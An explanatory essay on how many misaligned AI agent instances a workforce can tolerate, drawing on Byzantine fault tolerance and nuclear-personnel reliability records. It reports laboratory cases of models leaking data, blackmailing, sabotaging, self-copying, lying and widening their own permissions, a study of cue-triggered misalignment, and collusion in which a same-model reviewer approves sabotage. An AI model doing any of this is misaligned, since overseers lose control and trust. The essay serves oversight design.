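# How large a fraction of misaligned instances a multi-agent AI workforce can tolerate

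## What it means to tolerate a fraction of untrustworthy members

A multi-agent AI workforce is a group of AI agents that an organisation runs at the same time on its own work, often as many copies of one model. Each running copy is an *instance*, with its own task, its own context (the instructions, documents and earlier output it works from) and its own permissions. An instance is *misaligned* when it pursues something that its developers or deployers did not intend, knowingly or not. Banks, armies and power stations have rules that are supposed to work even when some staff are dishonest. AI agents raise the same problem in larger numbers, and the question is how many can be misaligned before the checks they perform on one another stop working.

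An AI workforce can already include thousands of agents that all depend on a single model. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) put the workforce at roughly 10,000 agents and the time at about 88 hours. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), one internal model powered the agents, which sent 2.7 million messages, an average of more than eight a second. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take a person 7,500 hours. OpenAI moved the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available partway through, so one decision changed the whole workforce. OpenAI ran the agents under monitoring and isolation and reported no misconduct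 by them.

### AI agents as insiders

An *insider* is anyone, human or AI, who could use authorised access to do harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should apply the term to AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, issued the memorandum in June 2026. It reduces the definition of insider risk in existing American policy to two elements: the insider has authorised access to something valuable and takes an action that does damage. Intent is not required, since the policy covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so nobody has to settle whether a model acts with intent before calling it an insider.

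The memorandum has ample evidence of access. AI models now run on the US Department of War's classified networks, and the department's own platform, GenAI.mil, has reached over 1.3 million users. The evidence of damaging action comes mostly from laboratories, where researchers have seen models leak information, blackmail, sabotage tasks and try to copy themselves elsewhere, and also lie about it or quietly widen their own permissions. Pistillo and colleagues grant that behaviour in a controlled adversarial test may not appear in deployment. They object that most insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so the programmes that vet and monitor staff may not cover AI models at all. They want adversarial testing before access, continuous monitoring after it, and control measures that would prevent harm even from a model that got past both.

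Treating an AI agent as an insider makes sense as far as access goes, but the further claim that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one is harder to accept. The memorandum's human examples, among them Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency, were individuals, and Hanssen's treachery was very little evidence about whether his colleagues could be trusted. Among ten thousand instances of one model, whatever makes one untrustworthy may well make the others untrustworthy too, and any calculation of the fraction a workforce can tolerate depends on how likely that is.

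### When one bad member is enough

Some harms need only one insider. An instance that can read a secret can leak it, and an instance with the right to delete a shared database can delete it. Let *p* stand for the untrustworthy fraction: the share of members who would misuse their access, or approve another's misuse, in the situation considered. If members are independent, each is trustworthy with probability 1 − p, all N of them are trustworthy with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one bad member is

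1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of 10,000 agents independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being untrustworthy, the chance that at least one of them is untrustworthy is about 1%. It rises to 9.5% if each agent's chance is one in 100,000, and to 63% if it is one in 10,000. When the overall chance is small, it is close to the number of agents multiplied by each agent's chance, so an organisation that uses ten times as many agents must make each one ten times less likely to be untrustworthy to keep the overall chance the same.

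A p of one in a million is also very hard to establish. By a standard statistical rule, 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million requires about three million independent trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble the agents' real work. The other way to lower the risk is to reduce N, which counts only the members who hold the dangerous permission. If 100 of the 10,000 instances can read the secret and p is one in a million, the chance that at least one of them is bad is about 0.01%.

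The formula assumes that instances are independent, which is the pessimistic assumption here. If the instances are all trustworthy or all untrustworthy together, the chance that at least one is bad is p, or one in a million, instead of 1%. The expected number of bad instances is 0.01 in both cases, but independence gives a 1% chance of having any, nearly always just one, while perfect dependence gives a one-in-a-million chance of having 10,000. Perfect dependence is therefore safer for a harm that one insider can do alone, but much worse for everything that relies on members checking each other.

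### When the harm takes a pair

An old defence against a single insider is to require a second person. A payment may need two approvals, and a code change may need both an author and a reviewer. Causing harm then requires *collusion*, in which two untrustworthy members act together, either by agreement or because they have similar dispositions. The second kind is easy to imagine among copies of one model, since a reviewer with the same disposition as the author may approve the author's sabotage without any communication between them.

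If each of the two members independently has probability p of being bad, the chance that both are bad is p². For example, if p is 3%, that chance is 0.09%, or about one pair in 1,100.

Dependence enters through the correlation *ρ*, which measures how far one member's untrustworthiness predicts another's, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all or none). The formula takes three lines to derive. Let X equal 1 if the first member is untrustworthy and 0 if not, and let Y do the same for the second. Each has average p and variance p(1 − p). The chance that both are bad is the average of the product XY, and by definition the covariance of X and Y is that average minus p². Since the correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, the covariance is ρp(1 − p), and so

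P(both bad) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

At p = 3% and ρ = 0.1, the second term is 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.29%, and the total is about 0.38%, more than four times the figure for independent members. At ρ = 1, the total is 3%, so the second member adds no protection. If the author is bad, the probability that the reviewer is also bad is p + ρ(1 − p), which is 3% when ρ = 0 and 12.7% when ρ = 0.1.

A correlation of 0.1 would look negligible in most social research. It matters here because p² is so small that almost any dependence swamps it; the second term overtakes the first as soon as ρ exceeds roughly p itself. It also weakens the usual remedy, which is to screen members better and so reduce p:

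| Correlation ρ | Both bad, p = 3% | Both bad, p = 0.3% | Gain from tenfold better screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.0009% | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 0.38% | 0.031% | about 12 times |
| 1 | 3% | 0.3% | 10 times |

Under independence, screening pays twice, once for each member of the pair. With even a modest correlation it pays little more than once.

The 0.09% chance that both members of a pair are untrustworthy assumes that the organisation decides who is paired with whom. With p = 3%, about 300 of 10,000 members are untrustworthy, and they could form about 45,000 pairs among themselves. If an untrustworthy member can choose its own reviewer, or keep resubmitting until it gets another untrustworthy member, the chance of such a pair is closer to 100% than to 0.09%.

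The correlation typically comes from *shared compromise*, in which one cause, such as a training flaw or a tool they all use, makes many members untrustworthy at once. When OpenAI changed models mid-run, for example, any flaw in the new version would have affected every agent moved to it at the same time.

### When the harm takes a quorum

Larger groups can decide by vote. A *quorum* is the number of members who must agree before an act goes ahead. Raising it makes harmful acts harder to force through but good ones easier to block. With ten members and a quorum of seven, it takes seven bad members to force a harmful act through but only four to block every good one. With a quorum of ten, a single bad member can stop all work. Whether a workforce can tolerate a given number of bad members may therefore depend on whether tolerating them means only preventing harm or also getting work done.

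Computer science offers two thresholds for how many bad members a group can tolerate. The simpler one is that a majority vote works as long as fewer than half the voters are bad. Schneider, in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), stated that a system of replicated computers needs at least 2t + 1 replicas to survive t arbitrary failures, because the remaining t + 1 still form a majority and give the correct output. By this count, 10,000 voters can tolerate 4,999 bad ones. If a bad member can do nothing worse than stop in a way that others notice, t + 1 replicas are enough, because any answer that arrives is correct.

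A majority vote depends on the honest voters all answering the same question. They may not be if one member supplies the information the others vote on and tells them different things. This is an example of what engineers call a *Byzantine fault*, a failure in which a member may behave arbitrarily. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger, and some of whom are traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he gave.

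Three generals cannot do this if one is a traitor. Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1, "he said retreat". Lieutenant 1 now has conflicting messages, but he must attack because the commander is loyal.

Now suppose that the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2, who is loyal, truthfully reports, "he said retreat". Lieutenant 1 has the same evidence as before: an order to attack and a report of an order to retreat. He cannot tell the two cases apart, so he must attack in both. Lieutenant 2 is in a similar position, with an order to retreat and a report of an order to attack. For all he knows, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 is lying, so he must retreat. One loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, which the rules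 were meant to prevent.

Lamport and his co-authors warned readers to distrust informal arguments of this sort because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They referred readers to a rigorous proof in their earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980). In a note on that paper, Lamport recalled that engineers had generally assumed, wrongly, that three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

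Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, which follows from the impossibility of three generals coping with one traitor. Suppose a method let 3m generals cope with m traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of m of the 3m generals. A single traitor among the three would control at most m parts, which the method can handle, so the three generals could cope with one traitor. Since that is impossible, no such method exists. Bad members must therefore make up less than a third of the group, which means at most 3,333 in a group of 10,000.

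Adding a fourth general is enough to break the deadlock. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then takes the majority of the three versions he holds. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant holds two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three versions and reach the same answer, whatever it is.

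*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) gives perhaps the most intuitive reason for the one-third limit in networks where messages can arrive late. If f of the n members may be bad, the group must be able to decide after hearing from n − f members, because the bad ones may never answer. But the silent members may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the answers received are from bad members and only n − 2f are from honest ones. The honest answers outnumber the bad only if n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. This protection need not slow a small group much; the paper's replicated file service ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one.

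Lamport and colleagues proved that with unforgeable signatures, the loyal generals can agree on an order however many traitors there are. If the commander must sign his orders, the two lieutenants can show each other what they received, and if his signature is on both "attack" and "retreat", they know he is the traitor. But the order they agree on may still be a bad one, just as a signature proves which AI instance approved a payment but not whether it should have. A group that must also outvote bad opinions still needs an honest majority, which matches the figure Lamport's note gives for systems with signatures, 2m + 1 members for m faulty ones.

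Thresholds of a half and a third are large and could give a false sense of safety. They apply to the number of members that are actually bad at one time. As Schneider pointed out, the number of failures t that a system tolerates doesn't measure how reliable its parts are, so the designer has to work out separately how likely it is that more than t will fail. If each of 10,000 instances independently has a 3% chance of being untrustworthy, the number of bad ones will be close to 300 and hardly ever above 350, far below a third (3,333). Castro and Liskov also assumed independent failures, and said that when someone is attacking the system, this requires each machine to run different code and a different operating system, and to have its own root password and administrator. A workforce of copies of one model does not meet the requirement for different code.

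Two workforces with the same average pairwise correlation can differ greatly in how likely bad members are to sway a vote. Suppose two workforces each have 10,000 members, p = 3% and an average ρ of 0.1. The first consists of copies of one model. There is a 0.31% chance that a shared flaw makes every copy bad, and otherwise each copy is bad independently with a probability of about 2.7%. The second consists of ten unrelated model families of 1,000 copies each, and each family has a 3% chance of being entirely bad and is otherwise entirely sound. In both workforces, the chance that two randomly chosen members are both bad is 0.38%. Yet the chance that bad members make up at least half the workforce is 0.31% in the first and about five in a million in the second. The chance that they make up at least a third is 0.31% in the first and 0.015% in the second. How well a vote protects against bad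 members depends on how many separate things would have to go wrong, and that number can be one even with thousands of voters.

### Fixed members and triggered dispositions

So far we have assumed that each member is either good or bad, and that the bad ones could in principle be listed. This is accurate for some failures. An attacker might plant false instructions in the files of forty instances, or one department might deploy its own badly retrained version. The set of bad members is then fixed, p is its share of the total, and the organisation can solve the problem by finding those instances and shutting them down.

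Misalignment that comes from training may also take a form in which every copy has the same disposition but only some situations trigger it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models of this kind. It builds on the discovery that a model fine-tuned (given further training) to write insecure code also misbehaves in unrelated conversations, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers tested a proposed remedy, which was to mix ordinary helpful conversations in with the insecure code. It seemed to work on the usual test questions, where OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. But when the researchers added a harmless instruction that resembled the training data, to format answers as a Python string, a model trained on 20% insecure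 code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Models fine-tuned on up to 10,000 examples of good conduct after the insecure code also behaved well on the standard questions but badly when the prompt contained coding cues.

These experiments were small and artificial. The researchers had deliberately corrupted the models, which misbehaved in their answers to questions rather than by sabotaging work. Still, the experiments show that a model can behave this way and that passing standard tests does not rule it out.

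With a disposition like this, "the fraction of misaligned instances" has no single value. If a workforce consists of 10,000 copies of the model that misbehaves 22.3% of the time when it meets the cue, all of them carry the disposition, so in one sense the fraction is 100%. Yet hardly any will misbehave on a day when no task contains the cue, while on a day when every task contains it, about 2,200 will misbehave on any given question, and a different 2,200 on the next. Shutting down the instances that misbehaved achieves nothing, because their replacements are the same model. But catching one instance misbehaving provides evidence about all the rest, whereas catching one of the forty instances with planted files does not.

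*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that software design faults are systematic, so a program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. Failures look random only because nobody can predict which inputs will arrive. Strictly, then, a program has a failure rate only in a particular environment. A language model adds some randomness, since the same prompt can yield different answers, but a workforce's p still depends on its mix of tasks as well as on the model.

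Triggers also make misbehavior correlated across instances. Suppose that one task in ten contains the cue, and that the model misbehaves on 22.3% of tasks with the cue and never on the others. Averaged over all tasks, p is 2.2%, and if author and reviewer were independent they would both misbehave on 0.05% of tasks. But they work on the same task, so either both see the cue or neither does. The chance that both misbehave is therefore 0.1 × 0.223², or 0.5%, which is ten times as high and corresponds to a ρ of about 0.2, even though the two instances have exchanged no messages and made no plan. Eckhardt and Lee had found the same effect in programs that face demands of varying difficulty, a result that *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the first major breakthrough in modelling diversity. The chance of a joint failure exceeds p² by the variance of the failure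 rate across situations, so checking gets worse as difficulty becomes more uneven. A reviewer whose context leaves out the cue could therefore be a far better check than one that reads everything the author read, even if both are copies of one model.

A voting group's average misalignment rate can be very misleading, because the rate can be much higher in some situations. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on data that was 90% insecure code. Its rate of misaligned answers stayed below 2.1% on the standard questions, so a workforce of such copies would be well within both the one-third and one-half thresholds. With the coding cue present, the rate was 43.3%, which is below one half but well above one third.

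## Nuclear weapons crews: reliability screening and the two-person rule

The United States protects its nuclear weapons from its own personnel in two main ways. It screens the people who handle them, which lowers the untrustworthy fraction p, and it forbids anyone to handle them alone, which helps unless the two members of a team misbehave together. For some years the armed forces released counts of people who lost their clearance to do this work, which allow only a rough estimate of p.

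### Screening, certification and removal

The Department of Defense uses the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) to decide who may work with nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. The program's governing manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), defines a post as "critical" if the holder, such as a missile crew member, has both access to a weapon and the technical knowledge to damage or launch it. A post is "controlled" if the holder, such as a crane operator or guard, has access without that knowledge. Clerks and cooks are outside the program. Units must keep the number of critical and controlled posts to the minimum the mission requires, which limits N, the number of people who could do harm alone.

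A candidate needs a recent background investigation, at Top Secret level for critical posts and Secret for controlled ones. Medical staff examine the candidate's health records, and a laboratory tests for drugs. A certifying official then reads the personnel file, interviews the candidate in person and makes what the manual calls an "overall common sense judgment". A more senior reviewing official must have already put the certifying official through the same screening.

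Evaluation continues after certification. The certifying official must observe members frequently, and members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) adds a drug test every calendar year for military members and warns that people who fail to report a colleague may cast doubt on their own reliability.

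If a doubt arises about someone's reliability, the certifying official can suspend them for up to three months, and can extend the suspension to a year. To decertify someone, the certifying official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and the reviewing official then examines the case. If the two agree, the person leaves the post and the decision stays on the record. The head of the service or agency can later reinstate them if the original problem no longer exists.

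When a unit needs someone whose background investigation isn't finished, the certifying official can grant an interim certification, but two people with interim certifications may not form a two-person team. The Department of Defense thus prevents both members of a team from having the same weakness, an unfinished investigation.

### Two officers and two launch centres

The *two-person rule* requires two authorised people to be present and agree before a critical act goes ahead. In the Air Force's version, each must also know the task well enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other.

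Two officers staff each underground launch centre for the Minuteman, the American land-based nuclear missile. When a launch order arrives, they compare its code with one in a sealed envelope, which they keep in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock. If both accept the order as genuine, they each insert a launch key and turn the keys at the same time. The keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both.

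*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) describes a system in which four officers in two separate centres of the same squadron must each decide to launch the missiles, and any other centre can send an "inhibit" command. An unauthorised launch therefore requires two bad pairs of officers, and the other centres must fail to stop it in time. The system also gives a bad crew some power, at least in principle, to obstruct a legitimate launch.

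These checks apply to the people who carry out an order. The officers verify that the order is authentic but don't assess whether it is wise, and the president can give it without anyone's agreement.

Adding people also stops working if the whole group is bad. Abrams pointed out that in 1991 the navy had no coded locks on its submarine missiles, so it could not have stopped a captain and several officers from launching one without higher authority. The navy has since put some of the launch keys in safes whose combination arrives with the launch order. This protection does not depend on p or ρ among the crew, because nobody on board knows the combination beforehand.

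### What the decertification figures measure

Abrams compiled the Defense Department's annual counts for 1975 to 1990. These are five of the sixteen years:

| Year | People in the programme | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

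Drug abuse accounted for 30% of decertifications over the whole period. Another 20% were for mental, physical or character traits that made someone unreliable, 16% for courts martial, convictions or contempt for authority, 15% for poor attitude or motivation, 11% for alcohol and 8% for negligence. (Abrams prints a total of 66,503, but both the reasons and the yearly counts add up to 66,133.)

The programme is much smaller now. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 10,603 people in it at the end of 2016. A separate Air Force scheme covered another 36,464 security personnel, so the headcounts for 1990 and 2016 are not directly comparable. The services must still report decertifications every year, but totals for years after 1990 are hard to find in public sources.

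The decertification figures overstate p in one respect, because most of the listed reasons have little to do with a wish to misuse a weapon. A sergeant who smokes marijuana or dislikes the job is unlikely to steal a warhead. The Department of the Air Force stresses that losing certification is not a punishment and does not necessarily make someone unsuitable for other work.

They also leave out everyone the programme failed to catch, such as a spy whose behaviour gives a certifying official no reason to act. Abrams adds that commanders may tolerate some drug use because strict enforcement could lose them people they need. The rate also partly reflects policy. Abrams attributes its fall in the 1980s mainly to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" that the military introduced in 1981, and found no evidence that monitoring had become lax.

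The 1990 figure counts people removed over a year. The number present at any one moment depends on how long each had been unreliable before removal. Abrams inferred from the figure that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any moment, which is right if that time averaged a year. If it averaged a month, only about 160 of the 1,900 people removed were present at once, plus however many the programme never found.

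For deliberate misuse of a weapon, the overstatement is probably the much larger error. If only one in a hundred of the people decertified in 1990 would have misused one, that is 19 people. For a lesser failing, such as keeping quiet about a colleague, the true fraction may be far above 2.9%.

### Pairing the workforce of 1990

Suppose nonetheless that the 1,900 were the unreliable members, so that p is 2.86%, and that the services had paired all 66,510 people at random, making 33,255 pairs. If the members of each pair were independent, the chance that both were unreliable would be p², or 0.082%, which gives about 27 pairs. With a correlation of 0.1, the formula for dependent pairs gives 0.36%, or about 119 pairs.

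The second person is valuable in both cases. If partners' reliability were independent, about 1,870 pairs would have contained at least one unreliable member, and the partner would have been reliable in all but 27 of them. With ρ = 0.1, both members would have been unreliable in roughly one in 15 such pairs.

Correlation would also limit the gain from any improvement in screening, including catching people sooner. If those 1,900 people had each been present for only a month before removal, the expected number of pairs with two unreliable members would fall from 27 to 0.2 under independence, but only from 119 to 8 with ρ = 0.1.

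If a second launch centre is also required, the risk depends on whether unreliability is correlated between the centres as well as within them. Four independent officers would all be unreliable in about one in 1.5 million groups. If ρ is 0.1 within each pair but the two centres are independent, the figure is about one in 78,000. If whatever corrupts one centre also corrupts the other, it could be as high as the figure for a single pair, about one in 280.

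These are illustrations, since most of the 66,510 people never worked with launch keys. Real pairs were also not random. Partners usually share a unit, a commander and friends, which could make their failures correlated.

### Bangor: warnings that nobody passed on

Abrams describes four men with PRP certification and links to the Bangor submarine base in Washington State who killed themselves or other people between January 1989 and January 1990. An 18-year-old marine shot himself in a guard tower. A technician on the submarine *Alaska*, who would have helped carry out an order to fire its 24 missiles, murdered an elderly couple. A commander who had earlier served at Bangor stabbed two people to death and was arrested. According to the official account, which his family's lawyer disputed, a technician on the submarine *Michigan* shot and killed two crewmates, a shop clerk and then himself.

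None of these killings involved a nuclear weapon, and nothing suggests that the men influenced one another, but the cases are evidence about how well screening detects unreliable people. The marine had talked of killing himself, pierced his arms with a needle and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. He would have lost his certification if his colleagues had reported this behaviour, but none did. People also knew that the *Michigan* technician drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but his superiors never learned of it. The navy said it could find no fault in the screening of the *Alaska* technician.

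Although one report is enough, ten colleagues who notice a problem may be little more likely than one to produce it, because they share loyalties and customs and each may assume that somebody else has spoken up. If they decided independently and each had an even chance of reporting the problem, all ten would stay silent only about once in a thousand cases.

### Minot: a series of checks that failed together

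In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber without realizing that six carried nuclear warheads. The bomber sat overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

The crews who took the missiles out of storage, moved them, loaded them and flew them were all required to check them, and none did so properly. Their checks were not independent, probably because each crew assumed the previous one had checked. Four independent checks that each missed an error one time in twenty would all miss it only once in 160,000. Nobody at Minot meant any harm, but a malicious insider who had mislabelled the missiles would have faced the same four checks.

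### Malmstrom: misconduct across a whole base

Unreliable members were a large part of the workforce at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, one of three Minuteman bases, whereas at Bangor they were isolated individuals. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that investigators in a drug case had found answers to a monthly proficiency test on a launch officer's phone. He had sent them to 16 others, and when the Air Force approached the rest of the base's launch crews, 17 more officers admitted at least knowing about shared material. According to DVIDS, the military's news service, none of the 34 had reported it.

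The number kept growing, and by the end of January the Air Force had temporarily decertified 92 officers, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing in the Pentagon Briefing Room by Secretary James* (2014). In March, the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) put the number implicated at 100. Investigators had reviewed 88 of the cases, substantiating 79 and clearing nine officers, and had traced the cheating back to November 2011. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* divides the 79 by role: 71 had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without success, and five had known about the cheating and not reported it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* gives the number of launch officers at the base as roughly 190, so about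 42% of them were involved.

Two shared causes seem to have produced this, an incentive to score 100% and a network for exchanging answers. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores as a main or even the only basis for promotion, and crews came to regard anything below 100% as failure. When the Air Force retested all its launch crews, they averaged 95%, so few can have needed the answers to pass. The Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* quotes the investigators' report, which found that leaders demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" the ways in which crews helped one another to get them. *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that four junior officers were at the centre of the exchanges.

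The figures allow a rough estimate of ρ. The Air Force had about 500 launch officers at its three bases. If the 79 were the only ones involved, p was 16% across the force, and two independent officers would both have been involved 2.5% of the time. But crews come from a single base, and the chance that two officers drawn at random from the same base were both involved is 6.5%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3. That is three times the value used for the pairs of 1990. However, cheating on a test is very different from misusing a missile, and the estimate comes from one scandal that became famous because so many people took part.

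It also assumes that there was no cheating at the other two bases. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James heard the same complaints about pressure at all three, yet investigators found cheating at only one. Perhaps pressure leads to cheating only when a few people are willing to circulate answers. Or investigators may have missed cheating at the other two bases, where they relied largely on interviews and on asking crew members whether they knew of any, because they didn't have the contents of phones as they did at Malmstrom.

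For two years, the duty to report colleagues failed to expose the cheating. An officer who has accepted answers from a colleague cannot easily report him, and even officers who had not cheated kept quiet. According to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, the official report stated that the cheating might never have been discovered without the drug investigation. That investigation had begun in California, so it did not depend on the honesty of anyone at Malmstrom.

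Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear forces, blamed unrelenting tests and inspections for alienating crews and making them afraid to admit weaknesses. Reviews that the Secretary of Defense ordered in 2014 reached a similar view of the reliability programmes. According to GAO's summary, frequent inspections had left units more concerned with preparing for inspections than with making sure that people were reliable. Extra oversight can therefore raise ρ if it gives everyone the same reason to hide the same thing.

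Losing so many officers at once also made them hard to replace. If all 190 had been standing the usual eight alerts a month, the base needed 1,520 officer-shifts a month. The remaining 98 went up to ten alerts each, which covered 980. Staff officers filled some of the gap, and the Air Force sent crews from the other two bases because the problem had not, as far as anyone knew, spread there.

### No known unauthorised launch

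Nobody is known to have launched an American nuclear missile without authority in the 67 years since crews first stood alert in 1959, but that record is weak assurance for an event of this kind. If the risk had been constant, the usual rule for a run without failures would give 95% confidence only that it was below about 4.5% a year, or one launch every 22 years.

The record is even weaker evidence about the people. An unauthorised launch requires several officers to be untrustworthy, to have the means to launch, and not to be stopped by other centres. Where crews also need a code that comes with the order, all of them could be untrustworthy and there would still be no launch. The absence of unauthorised launches is good evidence that the whole arrangement works, at least in the conditions it has met, but it doesn't show how much of this is due to screening rather than the two-person rule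 or the codes. According to Abrams, in 1991 Britain had no special screening for nuclear personnel and no coded locks, and it too had no known unauthorised launch, although its force was far smaller.

Counts of attempted launches would be more informative than counts of actual launches. So would exercises in which one officer deliberately takes an unauthorised step and observers record how often the partner objects, or figures on how often both members of a team lost certification in the same year. Such data would measure ρ directly.

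Abrams noted that the rules of the time described the PRP as a peacetime programme whose procedures might be impractical in war, so unscreened people could end up in control of weapons during a crisis. No Minuteman crew has ever received a real order to launch, so decades of alert duty provide limited evidence of how crews would behave if they did.

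## Nuclear plants and materials: defences built for one insider

The main dangers from staff at civil nuclear sites are sabotage of a reactor and theft of material that could be made into a bomb. Operators screen their employees and sometimes make them work in pairs, as the armed forces do with weapons crews. They also use guards and barriers, and keep a running account of the material. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, found that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They also reported that many sites design their defences to stop only one insider at a time.

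### Screening, watching and counting

Camp and Williams explain in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides defences against insiders into two kinds. Preventive measures keep out or remove people who might do harm, and protective measures detect, delay and respond to a harmful act.

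Operators of American nuclear power stations start prevention with access authorisation, which means checking a person's background before letting them in without an escort. They also run a fitness-for-duty programme to detect drink, drugs and fatigue. The programme is partly meant to give reasonable assurance that staff are trustworthy and reliable, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). Each year, operators carry out one random drug and alcohol test for every two people in the programme. If those tested go straight back into the pool, about 39% of staff will be tested at least once that year.

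In June 2026 the commission proposed halving the random testing rate for operators' own employees, except those who do critical safety or security work. About 22% of the affected employees would face a random test each year. The law firm Pillsbury explains that these employees have tested positive and tried to cheat the test less often. Contractors and vendors would stay at the higher rate. Sites with so few staff that they could predict who would be tested next would have to join a larger testing pool.

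A failed drug test is weak evidence that a plant worker wants to steal or sabotage, as it is for weapons crews. An attempt to cheat the test is closer to the dishonesty that matters here. PNNL, a government laboratory, measured such attempts separately, using the plants' reports for 2016 to 2019.

Colleagues and supervisors are also supposed to notice and report worrying behaviour. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, 97% of whom had already worried a supervisor or colleague. The study covered only saboteurs, so it doesn't show how many harmless employees had caused similar worry. Colleagues also don't always report what they notice. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, before he was arrested in Yemen for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He had called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned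 them to look out if a holy war came, and apparently none of his fellow union members reported it.

The protective layers include guards, radiation detectors at exits and a two-person rule for certain areas. Plants also use material accounting, in which staff record what arrives, leaves and remains, and periodically measure the stock to see whether it matches the records. This can reveal a loss even if no one suspects a particular person, but it depends on accurate measurements and on the honesty of whoever records them.

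### The design basis threat

No site can defend itself against every possible attack, so regulators set a *design basis threat*, which specifies the number and capabilities of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes setting it as a political decision about how much operators must spend and how much risk society must accept. American weapons facilities must prepare for a larger threat than commercial power stations, and some low-risk sites have no design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission enlarged the threat for power stations in April 2003. The details are secret, but Bunn noted reports that it was still far smaller than the four teams of four or five attackers who struck on 11 September 2001.

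The cost of defence depends heavily on how many insiders the specified threat includes. A two-person rule is a strong defence against one insider, but if there are two who can work together, the site needs a third person or a barrier that neither insider can open. According to Bunn, Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

Experts have generally thought it was enough to plan for one insider. Bunn and Sagan report a survey of nuclear security specialists from most of the countries that hold highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Most respondents considered a single insider a highly credible threat. None gave that rating to a conspiracy of insiders, and only a few considered one even "somewhat credible". Their view would be reasonable if dishonest employees were rare, became dishonest independently, and did not seek each other out.

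### How often insiders work together

The main evidence comes from outside the nuclear industry. In a database compiled at RAND, an American research institute, about 10% of the crimes were conspiracies of insiders. Guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. The 41% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the staff were guards, but it does show that guards need checking too.

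The 10% figure is not an estimate of ρ, because the database counts crimes and not pairs of employees. It also depends on how good the defences were. The better a site's defence against one insider, the larger the share of its remaining risk that comes from two or more. A thief who can succeed alone has little reason to recruit anyone, but if a site always stops lone thieves, only groups can steal from it. High-value heists seem to follow this pattern. Among 23 attempted and successful heists that Sandia National Laboratories examined, conspiracies were more common than single insiders (Bunn and Sagan 2018, *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*).

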